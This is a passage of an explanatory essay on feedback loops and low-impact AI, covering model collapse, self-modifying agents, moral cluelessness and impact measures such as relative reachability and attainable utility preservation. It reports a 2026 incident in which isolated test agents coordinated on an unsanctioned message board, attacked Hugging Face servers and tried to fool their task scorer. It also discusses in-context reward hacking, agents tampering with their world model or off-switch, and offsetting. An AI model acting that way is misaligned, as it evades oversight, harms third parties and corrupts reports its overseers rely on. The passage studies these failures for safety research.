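Language models learn from text, and a growing share of text comes from language models. Hardt cites studies from 2024, including one by Shumailov and colleagues, in which repeated training on generated text degraded the models. Researchers call this *model collapse*. Later models could no longer produce some outputs that an early model could. Other studies found that keeping real data in the training data can prevent this.

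A simpler example shows why it matters whether each generation of data replaces the earlier data or is added to it. Suppose a model estimates the average weight of a peach from 100 real peaches, whose weights have a standard deviation of 20 grams. Its typical error is 20/√100, or 2 grams. The model then generates 100 artificial weights, with the same standard deviation, to train the next model.

If each generation trains only on the newest 100 weights, every round adds a new error of about 2 grams. The variances of independent errors add, so the typical error after t models is 2√t grams. It reaches 20 grams by the hundredth model and keeps growing.

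If the models keep all earlier data, the new weights make up only 1/t of the pool in generation t, so the new error counts for only 1/t as much. The typical error is then

2 · √(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds about 2.6 grams. The original peaches stay in the pool and anchor the estimate.

Accumulation has a disadvantage when the first model was wrong for some other reason, such as a biased source of text. Hardt compares two ways of adding fresh real data, ignoring sampling error. In the first, each round trains on a mixture of new real text and text from the latest model. If 10% of the mixture is real, the error shrinks by a tenth each round and halves in about seven rounds. In the second, each round adds the same mixture to a pool that keeps everything. The error still shrinks to zero, but only in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds, because each round's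 new real text is an ever smaller part of the pool. Halving the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

The proportion of real data can fall over time and still eliminate the error, as long as the shares add up to infinity. If the real share is 1/k in round k, starting from round 2, the error eventually vanishes. If it is 1/k², half of the original error remains forever. A small proportion of real text may therefore be enough to correct a model or may leave half of its error in place, depending on how quickly that proportion falls in later rounds.

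### An agent that changes its own policy

A feedback loop can also run entirely inside an agent. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) models an agent that can both act on the world and replace its own policy at every step. The paper starts from a 2016 proof by Everitt and colleagues that self-modification does no harm if the agent is perfectly rational, because such an agent has no reason to adopt a worse policy.

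The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ, so the most it can expect from any point onward is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. The agent may choose actions slightly worse than the best available, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or discount the future too steeply. For each of these four imperfections, the researchers work out the most value the agent could lose from step t onward, without discounting that loss for the steps before t.

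If the agent's choices fall short of the best by at most η, as judged at the first step, that loss can reach

the smaller of η / γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ).

The bound grows because the agent gives little weight to losses in the distant future. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the agent could schedule its own replacement at step 67 by a program that earns nothing from then on. The loss at step 67 is the full 10 units. Discounted to step 1, it is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, which is less than 0.01, so the agent may accept it as negligible. The table below gives the worst-case losses for γ = 0.9 and errors of 0.01, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

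| Imperfection | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices slightly worse than the best | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Slightly wrong utility function | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Errors in the utility function or beliefs do more harm at first, but they carry over to successors without growing. An agent with one of these errors still optimises perfectly by its own standards, so it never chooses a successor that would do worse by those standards.

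The loss from discounting too steeply doesn't compound either, but it can be unacceptably large from the start. If the correct discount factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9, the formula allows a loss of about 87 units out of a possible 100.

Only the first imperfection requires self-modification to grow. An agent that makes equally small mistakes but can't change its policy never loses more than η, because the limit applies again at every step. In the worst case, self-modification multiplies the loss by 1/γ per step, which acts like a loop gain of about 1.11 when γ is 0.9.

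These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no human corrects it, and they do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this way. They also note that the growing loss would not matter to someone who really discounts the future as the agent does. It would matter to a designer who cares about the long run and chose a small γ only to make planning easier.

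### Agents that read one another's output

A language model's outputs can affect its later outputs even if nobody retrains it and it never edits its own policy. Suppose a model writes the sign above a shop's peaches each morning, after reading its earlier signs and the sales that followed. "Fresh peaches" sells a little better than "Peaches", and "Picked this morning" sells better still. After some weeks the sign makes false claims, though a test of the first day's sign would have found nothing wrong. The model's parameters are the same, but its past outputs have changed its input. Researchers call this *in-context reward hacking* when the loop raises the model's score while causing harm that the score doesn't measure.

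If several agents can read the same text, one agent's output can become another's input. This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on separate cybersecurity tasks and intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

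The board began with one agent's message on the evening of July 8. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. When the attack accelerated on July 11, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined the attack. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, so knowing an agent's assigned task was not enough to predict what it would do.

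OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents compromised parts of both companies' systems and attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model. According to Business Standard (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and accessed limited private data. METR found that, during the period it studied, the agents never achieved their main aim of finding a general way to fool the program that scored their tasks.

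The numbers don't measure loop gain. OpenAI launched new batches of agents on July 10 and 11, so participation grew partly from new arrivals and partly from the influence of agents already there. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests never joined the board. METR also had to rely heavily on AI systems, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts.

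Even so, the incident is strong evidence that limits on separate agents may not limit the group. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected something much smaller. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that she had assumed a few agents had escaped separately, one agent had started several others, or OpenAI had set up a test with multiple agents.

Activity fell sharply after many of the runs ended early on July 12, including those of the main coordinators. A lack of useful results also contributed, according to METR, which could not establish why so many runs ended at once. The message board amplified the agents' activity for about three days, but the later decline doesn't show that the loop would have died out if the agents had kept running. In the credit simulation, the researchers could set the strength of the response, and retraining settled when the response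 was weak and diverged when it was strong. The results above on video recommendations, fresh training data and self-modification are mathematical, and they can't show whether a particular deployed system will damp or amplify an effect unless someone measures how strongly that system responds.

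## Which distant effects should count?

An agent changes the distant future even without a feedback loop. If the grocery's delivery van leaves a minute late, different drivers stop at the next traffic light, and after enough years different people have met, married and had children. No agent could satisfy a bound that covered all these effects, so someone has to decide which ones count. Moral philosophers faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because anyone who judges an action by its consequences needs to know how many of them to consider.

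### Do distant effects fade or cancel?

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore suggested that an action's effects fade until they amount only to "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area", and that these are unlikely to outweigh an obvious difference in the immediate effects. J. J. C. Smart assumed the same in 1973, and compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. In a feedback loop, effects that fade this way would mean a gain below 1.

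In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves imagines stopping on her way home to help an old woman across the road. This changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, which slightly delays or hurries the people they pass. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born and lives a different life, which affects who is born later. Greaves expects the number of people affected to grow with each generation.

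Greaves also rejects the idea that the good and bad effects cancel out. The argument uses the mathematics of random walks. Suppose an act has a foreseen benefit of 10 units, and each unforeseen effect independently adds or subtracts 1 unit with equal probability. The effects partly cancel, but the average size of their total still grows with the square root of their number.

| Unforeseen effects | Average size of their total | Chance that they outweigh the foreseen benefit |
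|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 49.6% |

With enough unforeseen effects, the question of which act will actually turn out better is close to a coin toss.

In 2000, James Lenman used this kind of ignorance to argue against *consequentialism*, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out the first steps of his argument, and an online reply with the same title as his paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, summarises the rest.

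1. Acts that affect who is born usually have vast effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many morally important acts affect who is born, and a great many trivial acts are among the causes of acts that do.
3. The foreseeable consequences of all these acts are therefore a tiny part of the total.
4. So we have no idea what reasons for action consequentialism gives us.
5. An adequate ethical theory has to guide our actions.
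6. Consequentialism is therefore not an adequate theory.

The online reply doubts most of this, arguing in particular that whether something matters is a separate question from whether anyone can keep track of it. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with general scepticism about knowledge. The possibility that our senses deceive us doesn't usually persuade people that there is no external world, and Dorsey thinks cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than that.

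Other moral theories have a version of this problem. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) describes a "paralysis argument" by Mogensen and MacAskill against theories that include a duty not to cause significant harm. If every act causes significant harm somewhere in the distant future, such a duty seems to forbid doing anything. An AI agent penalized for changing the world faces much the same problem.

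### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves responds by judging acts by their expected consequences. In the table above, the unforeseen effects are equally likely to be good or bad, so their expected total is zero in every row. The act still has an expected benefit of 10 units, even when it has almost a 50% chance of turning out badly.

The argument depends on a symmetry between possible distant effects. We can invent a story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, and an equally plausible one in which leaving her at the kerb does. If each story deserves the same probability as its counterpart, these possibilities cancel out when we compare the two acts. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and considers it harmless.

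Lenman had already objected to this kind of reasoning, which relies on a *principle of indifference*. The principle gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no more evidence for one than for another, but it can contradict itself. If you know only that a friend is about to take a book from a shelf, the principle gives red a probability of one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth when the options are red and nine other colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but argues that some restricted version must be true. The statistical analysis of medical trials, for example, usually starts from a flat distribution, which treats the possibilities evenly. Greaves points out that a patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice about which treatments are likely to help.

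Friederich thinks exact symmetry is too strict a requirement even in the example of the old woman. Helping her makes you more likely to have befriended her or fallen in love with her son five years later. He therefore proposes a weaker test, under which cluelessness is simple if we have no reason to think the unforeseeable consequences of either act would tend to be substantially better.

Cluelessness is *complex* when there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Estimates of its value count the young children's deaths it prevents. But saving children also changes the size of the population, both because they may have children themselves and because parents respond to lower child mortality. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Greaves also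 cites Emily Clough's worry that health services paid for by outsiders could weaken pressure on governments to provide their own. These effects have no matching opposites to cancel them out, because the arguments on the two sides are of different kinds.

One way to represent this state of mind is with a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. Suppose a donation's direct benefit is 10 units, and reasonable estimates of its effect through population range from −30 to +20. The total then ranges from −20 to +30, so some estimates favour donating and others don't. Greaves tentatively suggests that in such cases it may be indeterminate whether the act is permissible, which would explain why the choice feels so uncomfortable. As a difficulty for this account, she points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, yet most people make those decisions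 without feeling paralysed.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails, and that cluelessness is more of a problem than Greaves believes. Friederich keeps the distinction and usually explains it by how sensitive causal links are to background conditions. A link is *insensitive* if it would still hold under a wide range of conditions. Flipping a switch, for example, turns on the lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room. A link is *sensitive* if small changes would break it. The old woman's crossing leads to the birth of a particular child only if countless other conditions also hold, so calling the crossing "the" cause of that child is arbitrary. In Friederich's account, cluelessness is typically simple when the unforeseen effects depend on sensitive links, and typically complex when there is reason to suspect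 insensitive ones.

The difference between sensitive and insensitive links matters for bounding an agent. Chaos produces sensitive links. When a rival shop matches every price rise, the link is insensitive, because the shop responds in much the same way whatever the weather and whichever customers come in.

The arguments so far concern possibilities that someone can describe. A further problem is *unawareness*, where a possibility has not occurred to the person deciding. A grocer planning a new shop in 1985, for example, would not have thought of losing trade to online shopping, so she couldn't have assigned it a probability. Assuming that unknown possibilities are as likely to favour one act as the other means applying the principle of indifference to possibilities nobody has examined. This assumption looks especially weak when one act is much larger or harder to reverse than the other,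 since that act has more ways to produce a surprise.

### Counting what the agent predicts

Some research on low-impact AI counts only predicted impact, much as Greaves turns to expected consequences. Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate this with an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins by that vote. They say the breakfast should still count as low impact, because many minor events could have swung an election that close.

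In Naiff and Goel's even smaller example, lifting a finger now could disturb the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. They argue that people who talk about avoiding side effects usually mean effects that someone could at least roughly predict.

This answer works only if the AI forms a forecast for each breakfast first and then compares the forecasts. Suppose its model gives Alice a 50% chance of winning the election after either apricots or biscuits. The two forecasts are identical, so the predicted impact is zero and the breakfast counts as harmless. If the AI instead simulated one election after each breakfast and compared the winners, they might well differ, perhaps in half of all such pairs, and averaging those differences would give a large impact.

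A limit on predicted impact is therefore a different guarantee from the bound defined at the start. An agent can satisfy the limit even if its actions end up changing who becomes president.

Hájek (2024) raises a problem for realised impact in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. He argues that talk of "the" long-run consequences of each available act, including the acts nobody performs, rests on a startling assumption about what would have happened. If the world contains real chance, there may be no fact about who would have won had the voter eaten biscuits, only the probabilities of each result. Comparing forecasts avoids this problem because it doesn't require a single alternative history.

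How well the answer works depends on why the agent fails to predict an effect.

The peach agent's choice of price eventually changes which July days are wet, somewhere in the world and some years from now. The change is too far ahead for anyone to forecast, and the chance of rain on each date is the same in both forecasts, so the effect doesn't count. This seems right, because doing nothing would also change the weather compared with acting, and nobody could say which choice was safer. The same reasoning doesn't excuse releasing poison without knowing who will be hurt, which is Arbital's example. Each person's risk may be small, but the expected number of victims is easy to predict, so a measure that includes the number of victims would count this harm.

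An agent's model can leave out a systematic effect. Suppose the agent adds one cent to its price each day, on top of whatever adjustment its rivals' prices prompt, and its model treats those rivals' prices as fixed. The predicted impact is then a price one cent above the baseline, however the rivals respond. If they respond with a loop gain of 0.9, the actual difference settles at ten cents. If the gain is 1.02, the difference reaches $3.12 after a hundred days.

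Symmetry can't excuse this error, because there is no equally plausible story in which leaving the price alone would drive the rivals' prices up. The link is insensitive, and anyone who watched the rivals for a few weeks could discover it. If only predicted effects count, the agent is permitted to act only because its model is faulty. This is the most serious weakness of the predicted-impact rule, because a simple model is likely to leave out feedback that passes through other people and systems.

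Suppose a second AI knows the voter well enough to predict that Alice has a 90% chance of winning after apricots and a 10% chance after biscuits. The breakfast and the election result are the same as before, but the predicted impact has risen from zero to 80 percentage points.

This is reasonable in one way, because only the second AI can choose the president by choosing the breakfast. Armstrong and Levinstein consider an AI's limited foresight useful because it helps separate small accidental effects from the large deliberate ones they want to prevent. But they also point out that people might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI had acted, which could influence later AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. Under the same rule, an AI that forecast well enough to foresee all this might have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

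The rule also rewards ignorance. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent judged by its own world model has an incentive to alter that model until its plans look harmless. They think this incentive is stronger than the better-known incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a model with this error helps the agent achieve goals in the real world as well as improving its score. Armstrong and Levinstein raise a similar concern about how designers define the forecast. If the penalty refers to "the output of that box over there", an agent can change the penalty by physically altering the box.

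One of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals is meant to reduce the dependence on the AI's own foresight. The AI estimates what a far better reasoner could infer from evidence left in the world, perhaps fifty years later. An action has low impact if even this observer would struggle to tell whether the AI had ever been switched on. A good enough observer with all the evidence might always be able to tell, so they suggest measuring how much of the evidence the observer would need. This handles the better forecaster more sensibly than the basic rule does, but the AI still has to use its own limited model to guess what the observer would conclude. If that model leaves out the rivals' responses, the guess may leave them out too.

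### Why physical size is not enough

Even with a perfect forecast, we would still have to decide which predicted effects are relevant. Naiff and Goel use an example from Armstrong to argue against selecting effects by how much matter they move. An AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison, since all living people together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes and the Earth weighs about 15 trillion times as much. An AI with a penalty on displaced mass might even kill people if that helped it correct the orbits.

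Restricting the measure to large, visible objects doesn't help, since planets are large and visible. The measure is flawed because it gives weight to something people hardly care about and almost none to their lives.

Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, makes the same point with storms in an interview. A butterfly whose wingbeats change the world's weather a year later has probably not caused a side effect in any useful sense, but someone who deliberately steers a hurricane into a major city has. Part of the difference is that only the second act changes a forecast. But even if a brilliant forecaster could foresee that some act would move a shower over the ocean from Tuesday to Wednesday, the effect wouldn't matter. The same change over farmland could ruin a farmer's crop if it moved the rain to the day of the harvest.

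Filan's guest, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, agrees that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. She mentions another example of Armstrong's, in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The loss matters only if the water was special in some way. The splash looks the same either way, so the robot needs to know something about what people want from the water.

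### How much has to be specified

Low impact was attractive because it looked easier to define than everything people care about. That benefit may disappear if human values determine which effects are relevant. Krakovna is not certain that learning what counts as impact is any easier than learning values in general. She does see an advantage in giving impact its own part of the objective, which would be easier for people to inspect.

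Naiff and Goel are more hopeful, for several reasons. A measure can use things that nobody values for themselves, as long as they change whenever something important does. People would call the Moon's disappearance high-impact even if they didn't care about the Moon, because of everything that would follow. The measure also needs to be accurate mainly for small changes, because beyond the permitted region it only has to steer the agent back. Overestimating an impact is also relatively safe, since it only makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

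This last reason holds only if caution means doing less. The orbit example shows that an overestimate can be dangerous, because the AI gives so much weight to the positions of the planets that it is willing to sacrifice people to restore them. So a designer has to get the relative weights roughly right or prevent the agent from taking drastic steps to undo an effect.

Naiff and Goel also expect people to agree about impact more readily than about value. They note that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful, though not that it was good. Similarly, in Greaves's bednets example, people who disagree about whether a larger population is desirable can still agree that a large change in population is an important effect. An impact measure therefore avoids some of the hardest questions in complex cluelessness, though it still requires estimating how large the change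 would be. Its drawback is that it treats both saving and ending many lives as high-impact acts.

Agreement is less likely in smaller cases. Naiff and Goel themselves mention private blasphemy, which a believer may regard as a grave act and which the same person, after losing their faith, may regard as nothing. They suggest settling disagreements cautiously, by giving an act the highest impact that anyone assigns to it:

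impact = the larger of d_A and d_B,

where d_A and d_B are the impacts according to persons A and B. With two people this may be workable. But each additional person can only raise the figure, so among several billion people almost every act will be important to somebody. A ten-cent rise in the price of peaches would matter to the poorest shopper in town. Using an average or ignoring extreme views would leave the agent more freedom, but then someone must decide whose concerns to discount, and that is a disagreement about values again.

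The example of blasphemy also shows that judgments of impact depend on beliefs about the world. If an agent's model becomes more detailed, a concept of impact defined in the old model may no longer match what people meant by it. Suppose the owner of the grocery tells the peach agent not to harm "local shops", and the agent later learns that one of these shops has become a collection point for an online retailer. The agent must then decide whether the instruction still covers that shop. A designer can tell the agent to ask the owner in such cases, so people have to specify less beforehand, but asking works only for effects that the agent notices and the owner can judge.

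### What a workable test would need

A relevance test for the peach agent would start by listing outcomes that people in the town care about, such as what households spend on fruit and whether a shop closes. For each way that changing the price could lead to one of these outcomes, someone would then ask whether leaving the price alone could just as plausibly lead to the same outcome. If so, the test can usually ignore that route.

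Ignorance should count as an excuse only after a reasonable search. Friederich describes a traveller, Alice, who is hurrying to catch a boat when she reaches a fork with no signpost. She has no evidence favouring either road, but whether she catches the boat depends reliably on which one she takes. If she had a map in her bag, it would be odd to say that her choice had no predictable effect. The grocery's owner is in a similar position with rivals who display their prices publicly.

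When a route's direction is known but its strength is uncertain, the test should use a range of strengths instead of a best guess. Suppose the evidence puts the loop gain between 0.5 and 0.95. The effect of a steady push of one cent a day would then settle between 2 and 20 cents, and a cautious owner would use 20. If the range includes 1, the effect has no finite upper bound, and the agent should leave the price alone until someone narrows the range.

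The forecasts should come from a model that the agent can't alter, and someone has to compare them with what happens. Nobody can observe the baseline directly, but the owner can hold the price steady in randomly chosen weeks and compare those weeks with the others. This trial could reveal a rival's responses if they come within days and fade before the next week begins. It couldn't reveal that a grower will cut down an orchard three years later, so whether the test counts the orchard depends on whether someone included growers in the model.

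## How do impact measures put a number on an agent's effects?

An impact measure turns a decision about which effects count into a number that an agent can use when it chooses what to do. Most proposals share a form that Armstrong and Levinstein wrote as

U = u − μR.

Here u is the value of the task, R is the penalty for changing the world, and μ is the weight on that penalty. The agent picks the plan with the highest U. R is a predicted impact, since the agent has to choose before it knows the result.

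A penalty is more flexible than a ban. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot making an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes would stop the robot from breaking eggs. With a suitable penalty, the value of the omelette outweighs the loss of the eggs, but saving a few seconds crossing a room doesn't outweigh breaking a vase.

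The task value u needs an upper limit. Suppose the grocer lets a much more capable agent run the whole business, with μ = 10. An ordinary plan earns $90 and has a penalty of 1, so its U is 80. A plan to take over every food shop in the region earns $50,000 and has a penalty of 1,000, so its U is 40,000 and the agent prefers it. Raising μ only raises the profit at which a takeover becomes worthwhile. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore cap u but not R. If u can't exceed 100, the takeover's U is 100 − 10,000, or −9,900.

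The cap also limits the predicted impact of whatever the agent chooses. If doing nothing scores zero on both u and R, the agent never picks a plan with a negative U, so

R ≤ (cap on u) / μ.

With a cap of 100 and a weight of 10, the agent never chooses a plan with a predicted penalty above 10. Armstrong and Levinstein also want the agent to be able to get close to the cap fairly easily, which leaves it little to gain from extreme measures.

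### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. It works if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues show the problem that arises when other things change it too, using a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, and the measure penalizes the agent for a change it didn't cause. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which they call *interference*. A pricing agent with the same baseline would have a reason to keep peach prices from rising after a frost.

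The *inaction* baseline removes the incentive to interfere by comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted. The customer eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version in which the AI never gets switched on. To make that a real possibility, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They would also keep the AI in a sealed box, so that people's reactions to seeing it run don't add to the difference between the two worlds.

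But the inaction baseline creates a new problem. Suppose a vase is moving along a belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase differs from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for as long as the vase survives. The agent's best plan is to take the vase off, collect the reward, and put it back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*.

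*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) removes the incentive to offset by using a *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares the agent's action at every step with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

The stepwise comparison has to cover more than one step. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The agent therefore uses its world model to forecast what would happen if it took the action and if it did nothing, assuming no further action in either case, and compares the two forecasts. This detects the broken vase but misses some delayed effects, as the next section explains.

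Both inaction baselines also need a sensible definition of "doing nothing". Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so a penalty based on that default wouldn't penalize the agent for spilling coffee on the seats. A better default would be to keep following the road, but such a default is hard to define without referring to the particular task. One alternative is to let a person decide. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy whose reference point is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human, although it is used to judge how well an agent performs, not how much it changes the world.

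### Measures that compare whole futures

After choosing a baseline, a designer needs a way to measure the distance from it. Armstrong and Levinstein's main proposal describes the world with millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Futures with the same values for all the variables belong to one cell. If X means that the AI is on, the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

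R = max over cells | P(cell | X) − P(cell | not X) |.

The table shows how this works with only two variables, both about the grocer's town a year from now.

| Cell | AI off | Cautious AI | Ruthless AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals open, peaches under $4 | 45% | 44% | 10% |
| Rivals open, peaches $4 or more | 35% | 35% | 10% |
| A rival closed, peaches under $4 | 12% | 12% | 20% |
| A rival closed, peaches $4 or more | 8% | 9% | 60% |

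The cautious AI has a penalty of 0.01 and the ruthless one a penalty of 0.52.

The variables don't have to matter to anyone. Armstrong and Levinstein reason that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them, and that it can't easily work around billions of them. They admit that an extremely powerful AI might take control of the world and then set every variable to its usual value, so the penalty has to stop it before then. The variables also can't depend too directly on whether the AI is on. Its own electricity use would be a bad choice, but the whole county's would be fine if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

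Taking the maximum can miss a large change when there are many cells. Suppose the likely futures are spread evenly over a million cells, and the AI shifts them to a million different ones. No cell's probability has moved by more than one in a million, so R is almost zero. The formula detects an AI that steers the world toward one particular future, but it can miss one that makes the future very different and just as uncertain as before. Adding up the sizes of the changes would give 2, the highest possible total. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could also work.

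The previous section described their detectability test, in which a far better reasoner looks for signs that the AI was on. The idea is that someone who lived in 19th-century London and left no trace at all probably had a very low impact. Formally, the test looks for the smallest share ρ of the later evidence at which the expected value of

P(evidence | X) / P(evidence | not X),

or of the same ratio turned upside down, exceeds 10. An AI that rebuilt the world would be obvious from a tiny sample, while a harmless one might stay hidden until the reasoner had seen most of the evidence. A larger ρ therefore means a smaller impact, so a penalty based on this test has to fall as ρ rises, as 1 − ρ does.

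Another of their measures is the largest difference that knowing X makes to the expected value of any utility function in a large set. It resembles the measures that later researchers tested, which are based on what an agent could still achieve.

### Measures that compare what is still possible

Let reach(x, y) be how easily an agent in state x can get to state y. In a world without chance, reach(x, y) is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps in the shortest route, or 0 if there is no route. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. When chance is involved, reach(x, y) is the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy. With γ = 1, it depends only on whether the agent can get there, regardless of distance.

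A simple penalty is 1 − reach(s, b), where s is the current state and b is the baseline state. This *unreachability* measure has its highest value after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. An agent whose task requires one irreversible step has no reason to avoid others. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* to solve this problem. It averages the loss of reachability over all n possible states:

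R = (1/n) · Σ over y of max( reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0 ).

Suppose a room has ten vases, each either intact or broken, and γ is 1. With every vase intact, the agent can still reach every combination. Breaking one vase puts half the combinations out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and breaking all ten raises it to 0.999. Each broken vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, since people care more about being able to reach some of them.

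*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. For each goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect for that goal if it takes action a in state s and then pursues only goal i. The penalty adds up how far the action changes these values compared with doing nothing, ∅:

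penalty = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |.

Dividing by the total under inaction, Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), makes the result independent of the units. The agent's adjusted reward is then

r(s, a) − λ · penalty / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where r is the task reward and λ is the weight.

Suppose a stockroom robot has two auxiliary goals, keeping the floor swept and delivering a particular crate to the loading door. If it does nothing now, it could still earn 10 on the first goal and 8 on the second. Its shortest path to the task involves pushing the crate into a corner, after which the values are 10 and 2. The penalty is

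(|10 − 10| + |2 − 8|) / (10 + 8) = 6/18, or about 0.33.

With λ = 0.67, pushing the crate into the corner reduces the robot's reward by about 0.22, so it will take a longer path if the delay reduces its reward by less than that.

The robot would receive the same penalty if the second value rose from 8 to 14. Turner and colleagues penalise increases because an agent could otherwise, for example, disable its off-switch without penalty. When an agent is about to be shut down, disabling the switch increases its ability to pursue almost any goal, because it could achieve nothing once shut down. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising increases can also discourage improvements that people want.

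The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues expect an agent's ability to pursue one goal to depend on many of the same things as its ability to pursue another. For instance, breaking an expensive factory machine makes it harder to produce many different products, including any the designer forgot to mention.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give a reason for measures of this kind. A side effect matters because someone may want the agent to do another task in the same place later. Instead of a penalty, they add a reward for being able to do possible future tasks:

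reward = β · D · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ.

Here β is the weight and F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Each future task is to reach some goal state. In a deterministic world, its value Vᵢ is γ raised to the power of the number of steps needed to reach that state.

An agent with this reward would take the customer's sushi, because some future tasks might need it. The method therefore compares the agent with a baseline that has done nothing from the beginning. If the agent needs n steps to finish a future task and the baseline needs n′, the value becomes

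Vᵢ = γ^max(n, n′).

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the baseline needs 5 steps, so the value is at most 0.59. If the agent needs 3 steps, it still gets 0.59. If its side effects make it need 8, it gets 0.43. A task that would be impossible anyway, such as serving sushi the customer has already eaten, is worth nothing in either case. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in environments without randomness, this cap removes any incentive to interfere. It also creates the same incentives as relative reachability, since the 0.16 lost here equals the penalty that measure would give for the goal state.

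### Experiments in gridworlds

Researchers first tested these measures between 2018 and 2020 in *gridworlds*, simulated worlds of a few dozen squares where an agent moves one square at a time. A 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues combined the three baselines with unreachability and relative reachability, and a later version added AUP. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and a perfect model predicted what would happen if they did nothing. A score of 1 meant the best possible behaviour, and 0 meant the behaviour the level was designed to reveal.

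- On the sushi level, relative reachability and AUP with the starting-state baseline scored 0, because the agents took the dish. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.
- On the vase level, relative reachability with γ = 0.99 and the inaction baseline scored 0, because the agent put the vase back. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98.
- On a level where the agent had to move a box to reach its goal, unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, as did an agent with no penalty. They pushed the box into a corner. Relative reachability and AUP scored close to 1.

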